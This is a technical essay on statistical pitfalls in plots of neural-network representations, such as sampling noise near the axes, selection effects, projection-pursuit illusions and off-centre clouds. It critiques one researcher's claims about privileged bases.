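For 60,000 vectors in 24 dimensions, the pass rate in a single plane gives a mean of 1,861 points. The share of them that comes from near-axis vectors depends on how often one coordinate dominates. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026), an optimisation paper, includes a proof that a single coordinate's share of the squared length of a Gaussian vector follows the beta distribution Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2). (This is the one-dimensional case of the result in *An exponential improvement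 for Ramsey lower bounds*.) The rest of the calculation is short:

1. With n = 24, the probability that a given share exceeds 0.5625 is 1.58 × 10⁻⁵.
2. At most one of a vector's 24 shares can be that large, so the probability that a vector is near some axis is 24 times as high, or 0.00038.
3. Among 60,000 vectors, the expected number of near-axis vectors is 22.8.
4. Each appears 23 times, so together they supply 525 points, or 28% of the plot.

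Fewer than one vector in 2,500 thus accounts for more than a quarter of the points the reader sees. The number of near-axis vectors follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, with a standard deviation of √22.8 = 4.8. In about 19 plots out of 20, the number is between 14 and 32, so these vectors supply between 322 and 736 points.

Those points lie on the four arms of the plot (right, left, upper and lower). On average, 11.4 of the near-axis vectors point towards the positive end of their axis. In a combination plot, a vector near the positive end of axis k puts 24 − k points on the right arm and k − 1 on the upper arm. Averaged over all the axes, that is 11.5 points on each, so each arm receives an average of 11.4 × 11.5 = 131 points. The variance of that count is 11.4 times the average square of the numbers from 0 to 23, which is 180, so the variance is 2,055 and the standard deviation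 is 45. If the 131 points had come from 131 independent vectors, the standard deviation would have been 11.

Vectors with lower multiplicities also contribute, and including them requires a numerical integral. If the plot is divided into eight equal sectors, four centred on the arms and four on the diagonals, the results are:

| 45-degree sector centred on | Expected points | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent points |
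|---|---|---|---|
| an arm | 233 | 51 | 21 |
| a diagonal | 233 | 16 | 218 |

The last column is the square of the expected count divided by the variance of the count. Both kinds of sector contain the same number of points on average, but the count on an arm is as uncertain as if it were based on only 21 independent observations. The count in a diagonal sector varies almost as if all its points were independent.

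The count on an arm is typically off by about 22%, compared with 7% on a diagonal. In a grid of 24 such plots, which has 96 arms, about two arms should be off by 50% or more. This noise is enough to explain patches like the ones in the simulation.

The total number of points is also uncertain. Its standard deviation is 129, three times the 43 expected if the points were independent, so the 1,861 points are equivalent to about 207 independent ones. Equivalently, a randomly chosen point represents a vector that appears in the plot nine times on average.

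Biologists call this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having more data points than genuine replicates while treating all the data points as independent. When researchers treat pregnant rodents, for example, the mothers are the genuine replicates. The paper reports that more than half of published experiments in some fields have this flaw. In a plane-projection plot the replicates are the representations, so a reader who judges a patch by its number of points counts some representations 23 times.

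The formula N·E[m²] assumes that the representations are independent, but they may not be. A set of photographs contains groups of similar pictures, which a network is likely to represent by similar vectors. If one member of such a group lies near an axis, others probably do as well. The noise in a plot of real data can therefore be greater than these figures.

### Wider layers and sparser plots

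Bird observes that the artefact becomes more noticeable in higher dimensions, and attributes this to the smaller number of points. The same calculation for other layer widths, again with 60,000 vectors and ε = 0.75, supports this:

| Neurons | Near-axis vectors | Points they supply | Share of the plot | Relative standard deviation of that supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,269 | 24,950 | 39% | 2% |
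| 18 | 235 | 3,990 | 32% | 7% |
| 24 | 22.8 | 525 | 28% | 21% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 30 | 25% | 102% |

As the layer widens, near-axis vectors supply a slightly smaller share of the plot's points, but there are far fewer of these vectors and their number becomes much less predictable. In a layer of 32 neurons, 38% of plots should contain no near-axis vector and another 37% should contain exactly one. That one vector contributes 31 points to a plot that has about 123 on average. Two plots of the same distribution can therefore look different, one with a bright streak across an arm and the other without.

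These figures help to judge two cases in which Bird attributes unevenness in an isotropic network to this artefact. In the first, the plots of a 24-neuron network differed from those of its neighbours in the same figure. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because the noise on each arm is about 22%. In the second, the representations of an 18-neuron network looked slightly aligned with the axes. If that network's cloud is rotation-invariant, the number of near-axis points on each arm should vary by only about 11%, so chance could explain a faint pattern but not a strong one. Bird also allows that this alignment might be a coincidence of the particular training run. The calculation can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a lopsided cloud could contain many more or many fewer near-axis vectors.

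### More samples and more plots

According to Bird, neither averaging several plots nor increasing the sample size resolves the discrepancy between the axes and the diagonals, although it does shrink as the regions "converge to the mean at differing rates". This is partly right. Both the mean and the variance of a count are proportional to N, so its relative error is proportional to 1/√N in every sector:

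| Vectors | Relative error on an arm | Relative error on a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 22% | 7% |
| 600,000 | 7% | 2% |
| 6,000,000 | 2% | 0.7% |

The ratio between the two columns stays at about 3.2 however large the sample, so more data does not remove the relative discrepancy. The visible patches do fade, because the colour scale runs from zero to the maximum density and a variation of 2% would be hard to see. Both regions converge at the same rate as the sample grows, but an arm needs about ten times as many vectors as a diagonal for the same precision.

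Averaging plots has the same effect as enlarging the sample if the plots are independent. The average of ten plots, each made from 60,000 new vectors, is as noisy as a single plot of 600,000. This is harder to do with a trained network because the neurons fix the basis and the number of available images limits N.

### How difficult the statistics are

Bird describes the statistical analysis of the artefact as "currently a challenge" because it depends on the basis and the threshold and requires calculating the volumes of complicated regions on a high-dimensional sphere.

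In the simulated case, the most important region is the one containing the near-axis vectors. It consists of 48 spherical caps, one around each end of each axis, with a half-angle of 41.4 degrees. The caps do not overlap, because neighbouring axes are 90 degrees apart. Cook's formula gives the area of each cap, and their total area gives the same count as the beta distribution, 22.8 vectors. Vectors that pass in fewer planes occupy regions with more complicated shapes, but rotational symmetry reduces the variance calculation to two planes that share an axis. This involves only three of the 24 dimensions, so the integral is easy to compute numerically.

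If the basis vectors are not perpendicular, or there are more of them than dimensions, planes can overlap irregularly and no simple rule gives a vector's multiplicity. The formulas also don't apply to clouds that are not rotation-invariant, and the representations of most trained networks may form such clouds. For any cloud and basis, one can still find each representation's multiplicity by counting. If the representations are independent, the sum of the squared multiplicities estimates the variance of the total count.

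### Matching arms in permutation plots

Every point in a permutation plot has a mirror image, and the reflection swaps the right arm with the upper arm and the left arm with the lower arm. The right and upper arms therefore always have identical counts, as do the left and lower arms, so the four arms provide only two separate measurements.

Permutation plots increase the overlap near the axes, which is why Bird considers them more susceptible to the artefact. A near-axis vector now produces 46 points, 23 on each of two arms. But every other vector's points double as well, so the relative noise of the four arms together stays at 13%. For a single arm, it falls slightly, from 22% to 19%, because each near-axis vector now contributes equally to both of its arms, regardless of its neuron's index.

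The greater risk is that chance can produce the pattern a reader would expect from real alignment. If a few extra vectors happen to point towards the positive ends of their axes, a permutation plot always shows two equally bright arms at a right angle, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. In a combination plot, one arm can be bright without the other, but the right and upper arms still share many vectors, and their counts have a correlation of about 0.45. In both kinds of plot, matching arms are therefore weaker evidence of alignment than they appear.

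### Why spotlight curves cross at the axes

This correlation is strongest at every quarter turn, where the spotlight curves meet. There the cone points along an axis, and the cones in all 23 planes that share that axis contain the same representations, so ρ is exactly 1. As the cones turn towards different second axes, they contain different representations and the curves separate.

Bird saw such crossings in networks before training, including one with a layer of 10 neurons at ε = 0.8. For a rotation-invariant cloud, Cook's formula predicts that a cone at this setting contains about 16 of every 10,000 vectors, with a standard deviation of 4. This much variation is enough to make the curves fluctuate visibly between the crossings.

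Bird distinguishes real alignment from the crossings by comparing the mean of all the curves with the reference curve for the basis vectors. The two rose and fell together after training but not before. This is a better test than looking at where the curves cross, but the mean has the same weakness as the arms of a plane-projection plot.

With 24 neurons, the mean at 0 degrees is an average over only 23 different cones, and the cone along axis 1 counts 23 times while the cone along axis 23 counts once. The mean at 45 degrees is an average over 276 different cones, each counted once. At ε = 0.9, the cones within each group don't overlap, so their counts are almost independent for a rotation-invariant cloud. The variance of the mean curve is then about 16 times as large at 0 degrees as at 45, and its standard deviation about four times as large. The same is true at 90, 180 and 270 degrees,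 so a small bump or dip in the mean curve at any of these four angles can arise by chance.

Using both orders of each pair has the same drawback here as in the plots. It makes the mean curve equal at 0 and 90 degrees, because both values are equally weighted averages over the cones along all 24 axes. It also makes the curve equal at 180 and 270 degrees. If the curve has peaks at 0 and 90 degrees, their equal height comes from the method and adds no evidence of alignment.

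## Regression to the mean and directions chosen after looking

Bird attributes the extra noise on the axes to a missing "regression to the mean". Statisticians use that phrase for a different effect, which matters when someone notices a dense patch in a plot and investigates it.

### Galton's effect and Bird's

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1880s, after comparing the heights of parents and their adult children. Very tall parents tended to have tall children, but the children exceeded the average by only about two-thirds as much as their parents did. The children of very short parents were likewise closer to the average than their parents were.

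The general rule applies to any two measurements, X and Y. Rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If they follow a joint normal distribution, then

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z has mean 0 and is independent of X. Anyone who picks out the cases with X = x should therefore expect Y to average ρx. (For other distributions, ρx is the best straight-line prediction.) Nothing pulls the second value towards the average. An extreme first value usually owes something to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over.

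Bird writes that fluctuations away from the axes shrink more "due to differing effective sample sizes", meaning that averages over dependent values converge slowly. This explanation involves no selected cases and no second measurement.

Both effects depend on a correlation, though, so Bird's phrase has one accurate reading. Suppose someone picks the plane of neurons 1 and 2 because its count near axis 1 is two standard deviations above the mean. In the simulated plots, that count has a correlation of 0.68 with the corresponding count in the plane of neurons 1 and 3, so the best prediction there is 1.36 standard deviations above the mean, which is about a third less. For counts near a diagonal, the correlation between planes is only 0.004, so the best prediction is almost exactly the mean.

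If a cloud has no preferred direction, a dense patch on an axis won't persist in the next sample. The new sample is independent of the old one, so ρ is 0 and the expected number of points on an arm returns to 233, however many it had before. More vectors make the axes less noisy, but testing a patch that someone has already singled out requires different vectors.

### Checking a patch against the other half of the data

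Split-half replication provides those vectors. The investigator divides the data at random, uses one half to choose the direction that looks densest, and measures that direction in the other half. Choosing the direction does not bias this measurement, because the choice used only the first half.

For example, take 60,000 representations in a layer of 24 neurons and split them into halves of 30,000. Each neuron's axis has a positive and a negative end, which makes 48 ends. Count the representations in a cone around each end, with ε = 0.6, which gives a half-angle of 53 degrees. In a rotation-invariant cloud, each cone contains about 23 representations from each half, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The table gives the expected counts for the fullest cone in the first half, and for the same cone in the second half, under three assumptions:

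| Cloud | First half | Same cone, second half |
|---|---|---|
| No preferred direction | 34 | 23 |
| Real differences between cones, as large as the sampling noise | 39 | 31 |
| No preferred direction, plus 60 representations on one end of an axis | 53 | 53 |

In the first row, the winning cone looks about 50% denser than average, but the whole excess disappears in the second half. In the middle row, real differences account for half the variance of the counts, so the correlation between the halves is 0.5 and about half the excess remains. A real cluster containing only 0.1% of the data keeps its full excess in the second half.

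The two halves must be independent. If a data set contains groups of near-duplicate photographs, a random split puts some of each group in each half, and a patch that arose by chance in one half can then reappear in the other. The investigator should therefore keep each group together in one half. Halving the sample also makes the relative noise 1.4 times as large.

Replication shows that a patch belongs to the cloud, but not that the axes are special. Both halves come from the same network, so a cluster that training happened to put near an axis will appear in both. Finding out whether training tends to put clusters there requires replication across training runs. Bird's appendix figures provide this, with five separately trained networks for each activation function.

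### The best match among 768 neurons

Suppose an investigator fits a linear classifier to separate French from English text using a language model's 768-dimensional representations. The investigator then looks for the neuron that best matches the classifier's direction.

If the direction is unrelated to the neurons, its coordinates are those of a random unit vector, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The size of the largest coordinate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, cite a lemma of Poincaré's that one coordinate, multiplied by the square root of the dimension, becomes normal as the dimension grows. The largest of 768 such values, ignoring signs, is typically about 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so the largest coordinate is typically about 3.3 × 0.036, or 0.12.

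The investigator looked at 768 neurons and reported the best match, which had a coordinate of 0.12. Half of all random directions have a match at least that good. A coordinate of 0.12 is more than three times the typical size, but it would occur by chance only about once in 1,100 cases if the neuron had been chosen in advance. When the best of 768 neurons is reported, its coordinate has to reach about 0.144 before chance produces it less than 5% of the time. If the investigator also tried 1,000 directions and reported the best pair, chance alone would typically give 0.18.

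Even 0.12 is a poor match in absolute terms. The neuron's axis is 83 degrees from the direction, and the neuron accounts for only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length.

Split-half replication doesn't solve this problem. With enough text, a classifier fitted to each half will give nearly the same direction, so both halves will pick the same neuron at about 0.12 even if the match is an accident of where the direction lies relative to the axes. That value should be compared with the largest coordinate of a random direction, not with a typical coordinate. Even this comparison can be too lenient if a few coordinates have extreme values, as in the residual streams that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, because a fitted direction may put unusually large or small weights on those coordinates for reasons unrelated to French.

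### Planes picked by hand

Selection also affects Bird's evidence for grandmother neurons. Bird used a signed version of SRM, which subtracts the number of representations in the opposite cone, on an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the CIFAR photographs. The photographs fall into ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks, but the autoencoder never received the labels. Bird picked three planes by hand and drew a separate curve for each class.

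In each plane, the representations lay strongly along one privileged direction. Bird calls this direction a neuron, even though the network's activation function used a rotated basis. One neuron was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer, so Bird interpreted it as detecting woodland scenes and the absence of sky and water. A second was positive for vehicles and negative for dogs and cats. The third was negative for aeroplanes and trucks and positive for dogs, frogs, cats and cars. Bird suggested it detected eyes, and that the network might mistake car headlights for them.

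The choice doesn't easily explain the alignment itself, since none of these peaks existed before training. The names are less well supported, because ten classes can form two groups in 511 ways, and many of those groupings would suggest some label to a person who knows the photographs. Bird calls the interpretations subjective and reports that some neurons showed no such variation between classes, but doesn't say how many neurons were inspected, so a reader can't judge how surprising it is to find three good interpretations.

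The classes can fall in a sensible order without a special neuron. If a network places ships near aeroplanes and dogs near cats, many directions through the cloud of representations will separate vehicles from animals. Bird found several neurons very similar to the first, and argues that their consistent alignment makes this explanation less likely. Bird also tried random bases and got no signal. However, a cone around a random direction may contain hardly any representations, in which case the graph is flat whether or not the classes have a meaningful order along that direction. Comparing each class's average activation along random directions would test whether they have such an order.

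One could test a proposed name by settling on it before collecting the evidence. For the supposed eye detector, people could mark which images in a new set, including some of horses and cars, contain visible eyes. If the name is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to the marked images than to the unmarked ones within each class. Bird recommends a similar test using the Broden data set, which has labels for many visual concepts.

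In a separate experiment, Bird compared a random basis, the standard basis and the privileged basis on the same trained network. The network had 10 neurons and reconstructed handwritten digits. Its activation function singled out the directions of the privileged basis, which was rotated from the standard one, so Bird knew before training which directions to test. At ε = 0.9, only the privileged basis gave a clear signal. This is good evidence that the peaks were specific to that basis and that SRM doesn't produce them for every basis.

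However, the comparison does not show how unusual a hand-picked plane is. To measure that, one would have to search a random basis in the same way and compare its best plane with the best plane in the privileged basis. A single random basis also does not show how much results vary between random bases. The standard basis showed one small peak, which Bird suggests may have appeared because a standard plane happens to lie close to a privileged one. This is plausible because each basis has 45 planes in ten dimensions, which gives 2,025 pairs that could lie close together by chance.

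### Why most projections look Gaussian

An investigator who isn't tied to the neurons can choose among infinitely many directions, nearly all of which will look dull. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved this in 1984 for a large class of data sets. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, states the theorem for n vectors in d dimensions, with both numbers growing, and a fixed σ² > 0. For every ε > 0 (here just a small tolerance), two conditions must hold:

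- the fraction of vectors whose squared length differs from σ²d by more than εd tends to zero;
- the fraction of pairs whose dot product exceeds εd in size tends to zero.

In other words, almost all the vectors have about the same length, and almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. The projections of the data onto a random direction then approach a normal distribution with variance σ². The data need not be random. For example, the corners of a cube centred on the origin satisfy both conditions.

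Dümbgen and Zerial proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the same holds for two-dimensional projections. If the lengths vary but the pairs are still nearly perpendicular, most projections look like a mixture of round Gaussian clouds of different widths. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian just because several projections look Gaussian.

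In 768 dimensions, most one-dimensional projections of a uniform solid cube look Gaussian, but the projection onto any of the 768 axes is flat from −1 to 1. A few Gaussian-looking projections in random directions are therefore weak evidence that a cloud is rotation-invariant. Looking along the neuron axes is worthwhile because they may be among the rare directions in which the projection doesn't look Gaussian.

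Real representations often violate the theorem's conditions. If each coordinate is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, its mean is 0.4, and the dot product of a typical pair of vectors is about 0.16d instead of nearly zero. The theorem also does not cover plane-projection plots, because their threshold keeps only the few vectors near each plane.

Meckes also gave a lower bound on the expected number of random directions one must try before finding a non-Gaussian one. The bound grows exponentially with the dimension, but it isn't useful in practice for real layers. If the data have variance 1 in every direction, the theorem behind it applies only above about 360,000 dimensions, and Meckes does not claim that the result is sharp.

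### Structure that a search finds in noise

Searching is much more effective than trying directions at random. In 1974, Jerome Friedman and John Tukey proposed projection pursuit, in which a computer looks for the projection that scores highest on some measure of interesting structure, such as clustering. But a search can find a high-scoring projection even in data that have no structure.

Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, demonstrated this with 2,000 points from a Gaussian ball in 1,000 dimensions. Along a random direction, the points formed the expected bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then chose directions from the data in three ways. The size of each illusion depends on α, the number of points divided by the number of dimensions, which is 2 here:

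- Along the direction of the cloud's average, the points had a mean of 1/√α = 0.71 instead of 0.
- Along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, they had a standard deviation of 1 + 1/√α = 1.71.
- K-means clustering, which divides points among a chosen number of centres, found two groups. In the direction that separates the centres, the theory predicts an empty gap from −0.71 to 0.71. (It is slightly inexact for this case.)

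If a point is left out of the search, the chosen direction doesn't depend on it, so its projection z onto that direction follows a standard normal distribution. When the search includes the point, the best direction shifts slightly to fit it. For the average, this shift changes z to z + 1/√α. For the principal component, it multiplies z by 1 + 1/√α, and for K-means it pushes z away from zero by 1/√α, which creates the gap. The illusion appears across the whole sample because the search includes every point in it.

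Split-half replication works well here because the directions are chosen from the first half alone, so every point in the second half is left out of the choice. The second half's mean along those directions returns to 0, its standard deviation returns to 1, and the gap fills in.

The illusions shrink slowly as data accumulate, since halving them takes four times as many points. They depend strongly on the width of the layer:

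| Neurons | Vectors | α | Standard deviation along the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60,000 | 2,500 | 1.02 |
| 768 | 60,000 | 78 | 1.11 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 2.4 | 1.64 |

The effect is negligible in Bird's narrow layers. But in a layer of 4,096 neurons, plotting the data on principal components, or using cluster centres as the basis for a plane-projection plot, should produce visible structure along the plotted axes even if the data are only noise.

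Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, later showed how far such a search can go in Gaussian noise with n points and d dimensions, as both grow. If d/n tends to zero, all projections look Gaussian. If d/n tends to infinity, any distribution can be approximated by some projection. If d/n tends to a positive constant, only some non-Gaussian distributions can be approximated.

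For this middle case, Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, found the exact limit on how far a one-dimensional projection of the noise can be from a standard normal distribution. The largest possible Wasserstein distance is 1/√α, and the projection onto the first principal component reaches it. The Wasserstein distance here is the smallest root-mean-square distance the points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also proved that some patterns are impossible. For example, when there are more than twice as many points as dimensions, no two-dimensional projection of the noise can place essentially all the points on the two axes of the plot.

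A projection may exist that no practical method can find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) determined exactly which one-dimensional distributions a large class of algorithms can produce from Gaussian noise when α stays finite. These algorithms' output changes at most in proportion to changes in the data, and they include many gradient-based methods.

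Their answer is simplest if the signs of the projected values are ignored. It uses a random walk that starts at zero and takes tiny Gaussian steps from time 0 to time 1, which would normally end in a standard normal distribution. The algorithm may multiply each step by a factor σ ≥ 0 that depends on the walk so far, but at every moment the average of (σ − 1)² can't exceed 1/α. The distributions the algorithm can reach are those of the walk's final distance from zero, and the limits of such distributions. Setting σ = 1 + 1/√α throughout gives the wide bell curve of the principal component. With 60,000 vectors and 24 neurons, 1/α is 0.0004, so σ can typically differ from 1 by only 2%.

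The full result, with signs, adds a drift to the walk, and the two share the same allowance. If one of these algorithms finds a projection outside the permitted set, the data probably aren't Gaussian noise. It is still an open problem which projections exist, including those that no such algorithm can find.

### Searching fewer directions

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied data with a signal in a few dimensions and pure Gaussian noise in the rest. Their search minimised excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 when half the points have one value and half another. If the number of points n is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some direction in the noise always reaches −2, because there are enough dimensions to choose which points go to which value. With fewer noise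 dimensions, the search still finds misleading minima, and they get deeper as dimensions are added.

Splitting the sample "exposes rather than repairs this failure", as they put it. The second half shows that the chosen direction is uninteresting, but not where the signal lies. Their remedy is to search only the dimensions that can contain the signal, when these are known.

Even within the correct dimensions, searching more of them requires a stronger signal. As Grozavescu and Girolami increased the number of searched dimensions from 2 to 32, the signal strength required for success grew roughly as the number of dimensions to the power 0.325, or by a factor of about 2.5. Their theory had suggested a power of 1/8, or a factor of 1.4. A straight line or a logarithm fitted the measurements almost as well as the power law, so the 0.325 exponent summarizes the results over this range and is not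 an established law.

They also compared this search with one that first estimated the relevant dimensions using principal components. With 4,096 samples in 1,024 dimensions, knowing the dimensions in advance reduced the required signal by 58%. With 262,144 samples in 32 dimensions, the principal-component search needed less than half the signal that the other search did, because it used differences in variance, which were easier to detect than kurtosis. The ratio of the two required signals scaled roughly as n/d² to the power 0.156, close to the predicted 1/8. These results apply to two groups with different means, and the value of n/d² at which both searches needed the same signal moved by up to two orders of magnitude when the setup changed.

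Bickel and colleagues proved that projections involving only a few of the original variables all look Gaussian in the limit, even when the ratio of dimensions to samples, d/n, stays finite and a search over all directions would find other shapes. Looking only along the neuron axes is an extreme case, since each projection involves a single variable. If someone examines 768 neurons on 10,000 Gaussian vectors and picks the one that looks least Gaussian, its cumulative distribution will typically differ from the normal one by at most about 2 percentage points.

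These results describe the distribution of all the vectors, but a plane-projection plot shows only a tiny fraction of them. In the 24-neuron simulation, the vectors near an axis make up 0.04% of the sample. Moving all of these vectors by one standard deviation would change a distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most about 0.02. A neuron's overall distribution can therefore look almost perfectly Gaussian even when far more or far fewer vectors than expected lie near its axis.

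## Off-centre data that appear as diagonal clusters

Chance and selection can make a cloud of data points look lopsided when it isn't. Bird also found a cloud that really is lopsided, for reasons unrelated to the neurons. Plots of autoencoders showed patches along the diagonals even before training, because the cloud's centre lies far from the origin, in a direction set by the random weights.

Bird reproduced the patches without a network. Each plot used 60,000 vectors drawn uniformly from the cube [0, 1]³⁰⁷², with one dimension for each number in a CIFAR photograph (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A matrix of standard normal random numbers mapped them to 24 dimensions, and the plot used a new random basis with ε = 0.75. The plots tended to show strong clusters near the diagonals. Bird calls this "spontaneous symmetry breaking", a term from physics. The matrix's distribution favours no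 direction, but each matrix drawn from it maps the centre of the cube to a point away from the origin, so the data lie off-centre in a particular direction.

### Three-quarters of the squared length in one direction

Write the map as h = Wx, where x is an input, W is the 24 × 3,072 matrix and h is the representation. Every coordinate of x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Each coordinate of h then has two parts:

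- The centre of the cloud contributes half the sum of 3,072 random weights. Over random choices of W, this has variance 3,072 × 1/4 = 768.
- The differences between inputs contribute a spread around that centre, with an average variance of 3,072 × 1/12 = 256.

The centre therefore accounts for 768/1,024, or 75%, of the average squared length. A typical representation lies about 30 degrees from the direction of the centre, and the cosine similarity between two representations (the cosine of the angle between them) averages about 0.75. The cloud is a single cluster in a random direction, like the test cloud in the opening section, but this cluster is broad and contains every point.

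This similarity comes from the inputs. Two random points in the cube have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and a random linear layer approximately preserves such similarities, as *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) explains. Replacing the cube with Gaussian inputs of the same mean and variance would give almost the same plots, because each coordinate of h is a sum of 3,072 independent contributions.

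Bird's real networks start in much the same state. Their initial weights are smaller, which shrinks the whole cloud without changing its shape, and their biases are zero, so they don't cancel the offset. CIFAR pixels average about 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 78% of the images' squared length lies in the shared direction.

The offset also makes the neurons differ from one another before training. In the simulation, half of the neurons have activations of the same sign for at least 88% of inputs. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) describes a related effect in untrained classifiers, which can assign most inputs to one class even when the classes are identical. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) predicts when this happens by comparing how much an output's mean varies across random initialisations with how much the output varies across inputs. In the simulation, these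 two quantities correspond to 768 and 256.

Large offsets are common in other networks too. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the outputs of a randomly initialised ResNet, and the outputs also point in similar directions when the inputs are random noise. Training doesn't necessarily remove the offset. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, by the last layer of GPT-2, the average representations of vocabulary items lay only 0.3 times as far from their common centre as that centre lay from the origin.

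### Why the cluster usually looks diagonal

An explanation of the diagonal patches has to include the threshold, which determines which planes show the cluster. Bird explains the patches only by the small chance that a random direction lands precisely on an axis, but it is just as unlikely to land precisely on a diagonal.

A diagonal cluster is most likely to appear in the plane of the two neurons where the cluster direction has its largest coordinates, ignoring signs. In 24 dimensions these two coordinates are usually similar in size, because the largest and second-largest of 24 random numbers seldom differ much. The second is typically about 0.8 times the first, which puts the cluster about 40 degrees from one axis and 50 from the other. Only about one random direction in 700 lies closer to an axis than to a diagonal in the plane chosen this way.

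Suppose the four largest coordinates hold 20%, 14%, 11% and 9% of the direction's squared length, which is a fairly typical case. The table gives approximate counts for some of the planes, treating the spread around the centre as round:

| Coordinates that define the plane | Share of the centre's squared length in the plane | Angle from the nearer axis | Points from 60,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
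| largest and second-largest | 34% | 40° | 70 |
| largest and third-largest | 31% | 37° | 30 |
| largest and fourth-largest | 29% | 34° | 16 |
| second- and third-largest | 25% | 42° | 4 |

The whole plot contains about 170 points, most of them from planes where the centre lies closer to a diagonal. The centre is below the threshold in all of these planes, at 34% against the required 56%. The visible points are the few representations that happen to lie unusually close to a plane. In the best plane they scatter by about 10 degrees around the direction of the projected centre, so the plot shows a compact patch even though the cloud is broad.

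The patch's quadrant depends on the signs of the two coordinates. The same cluster can fall in different quadrants in different planes, so it can produce several patches in an overlay. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of the number of clusters.

### The average over many bases is still round

The diagonal tendency appears in a typical plot but disappears when plots are averaged over random matrices. In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) use the same kind of random normal matrix, apart from a constant scale factor, and show that mapping a fixed input through a randomly chosen matrix gives a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Averaging over matrices therefore gives a rotation-invariant distribution for any set of inputs, including an off-centre cube.

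The average plot must then have the same density at every angle, because rare crowded plots balance the many sparse plots that have diagonal patches. About once in 2,600 random bases, the cluster direction lies within 41.4 degrees of an axis and passes in all 23 planes that contain that axis. If the cluster direction lay exactly on the axis, nearly all of the 60,000 representations would appear in each of those planes, and the plot would have almost 1.4 million points concentrated around the axis. One such plot contains more points than several thousand typical plots combined.

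Averaging a few dozen plots would probably miss these cases, so the diagonals would still look favoured. The points in one plot also aren't independent evidence about the basis. They share a centre, so a single random direction determines where most of them fall.

### Subtracting the mean

Bird's remedy is to standardise the inputs. For each of the 3,072 input coordinates, Bird subtracts the mean over the data set and divides by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the coordinate never varies. In the cube simulation every coordinate has the same standard deviation, so the division only changes the scale, and the correction comes entirely from subtracting the mean.

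After standardising, the centre lies at the origin and the covariance matrix of the representations is WWᵀ, if the small sampling error is ignored. The rows of W have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, because each contains 3,072 independent random numbers. A standard result in random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions, at roughly

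(1 ± √(24/3,072))²

times their average, or between 0.83 and 1.18. The longest principal direction is thus less than 20% longer than the shortest.

Small differences in variance affect angles more in 24 dimensions than in fewer dimensions. The cloud has about seven times the angular density of a perfectly round one along its widest principal direction, and about one-seventh along its narrowest. Randomly chosen plot axes are seldom close to either direction, and each arm combines many axes, so the number of points in an arm changes by only a few per cent. This is small compared with the 22% sampling error on an arm with 60,000 vectors.

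Diaconis and Freedman's theorem on Gaussian-looking projections gives a more general reason to expect a round cloud, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove a version with an error bound. For the corners of a centred cube, the bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to (d²/D)^(1/4), where D is the number of input dimensions and d is the number of output dimensions. With D = 3,072 and d = 24, this expression is already 0.66. The theorem therefore explains why the cloud tends to be round but guarantees little at this size, and the eigenvalue calculation is more informative.

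In Bird's plots, the standardised cubes looked much rounder, although slight structure occasionally remained. Sampling noise near the axes, which Bird mentions, is the better explanation. Bird also attributes some of the structure to the shape of the cube, but that is unlikely because summing thousands of coordinates leaves almost no trace of the corners.

Bird then compares these plots with a reference set meant to show what an unstructured cloud looks like. According to the text, the reference inputs are standard normal vectors, but according to the caption, they are standardised uniform samples from the cube, as in the preceding set. The caption may have been copied by mistake. If the caption is right, the two sets differ only in their random draws, and the comparison gives no evidence about Gaussian inputs. The calculation above does not depend on which description is correct.

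An average cosine similarity near zero after centring confirms that the offset is gone, but does not show that the remaining cloud is round. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of the language model Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Centring reduced their average cosine similarity from 0.362 to 0.002, and in the vision model DINOv2 from 0.298 to −0.001. The paper describes these values as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions. But *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have mean zero and equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(K − 1), which is close to zero when K is large. This holds even if the vectors form two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin.

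### Correlated pixels remain elongated

The cube simulation makes standardising look more effective than it is for photographs, because its 3,072 coordinates are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and standardising each pixel separately leaves those correlations in place.

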